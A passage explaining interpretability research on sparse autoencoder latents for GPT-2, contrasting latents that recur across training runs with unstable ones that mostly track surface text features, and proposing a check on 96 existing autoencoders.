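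The unstable latents, which almost never reappeared, were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, which nearly always did. Many of the unstable latents responded to surface features of the text. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions and 11.3% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" occurred in 4.1% and 32.0%. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction and passed the result back to GPT-2, removing unstable latents hurt its predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents.

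Taken together, the directions of the unstable latents filled much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise. But each run divided that region into latents differently. The problem is in how the autoencoder splits up the activation, and it would exist even without text edits.

So a latent can have one kind of instability without the other. The latent for "hurled" and "fled" might reappear in every run but drop to zero when "Mesozoic" enters the sentence, and a latent that appears in only one run could have a wide margin on every text that activates it. The two kinds of instability might still overlap in practice, since a latent that responds to a particular string of letters will switch off when a synonym removes that string. Researchers could check this on the 96 existing autoencoders by recording how often each latent reappears and how often a paraphrase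 switches it off.
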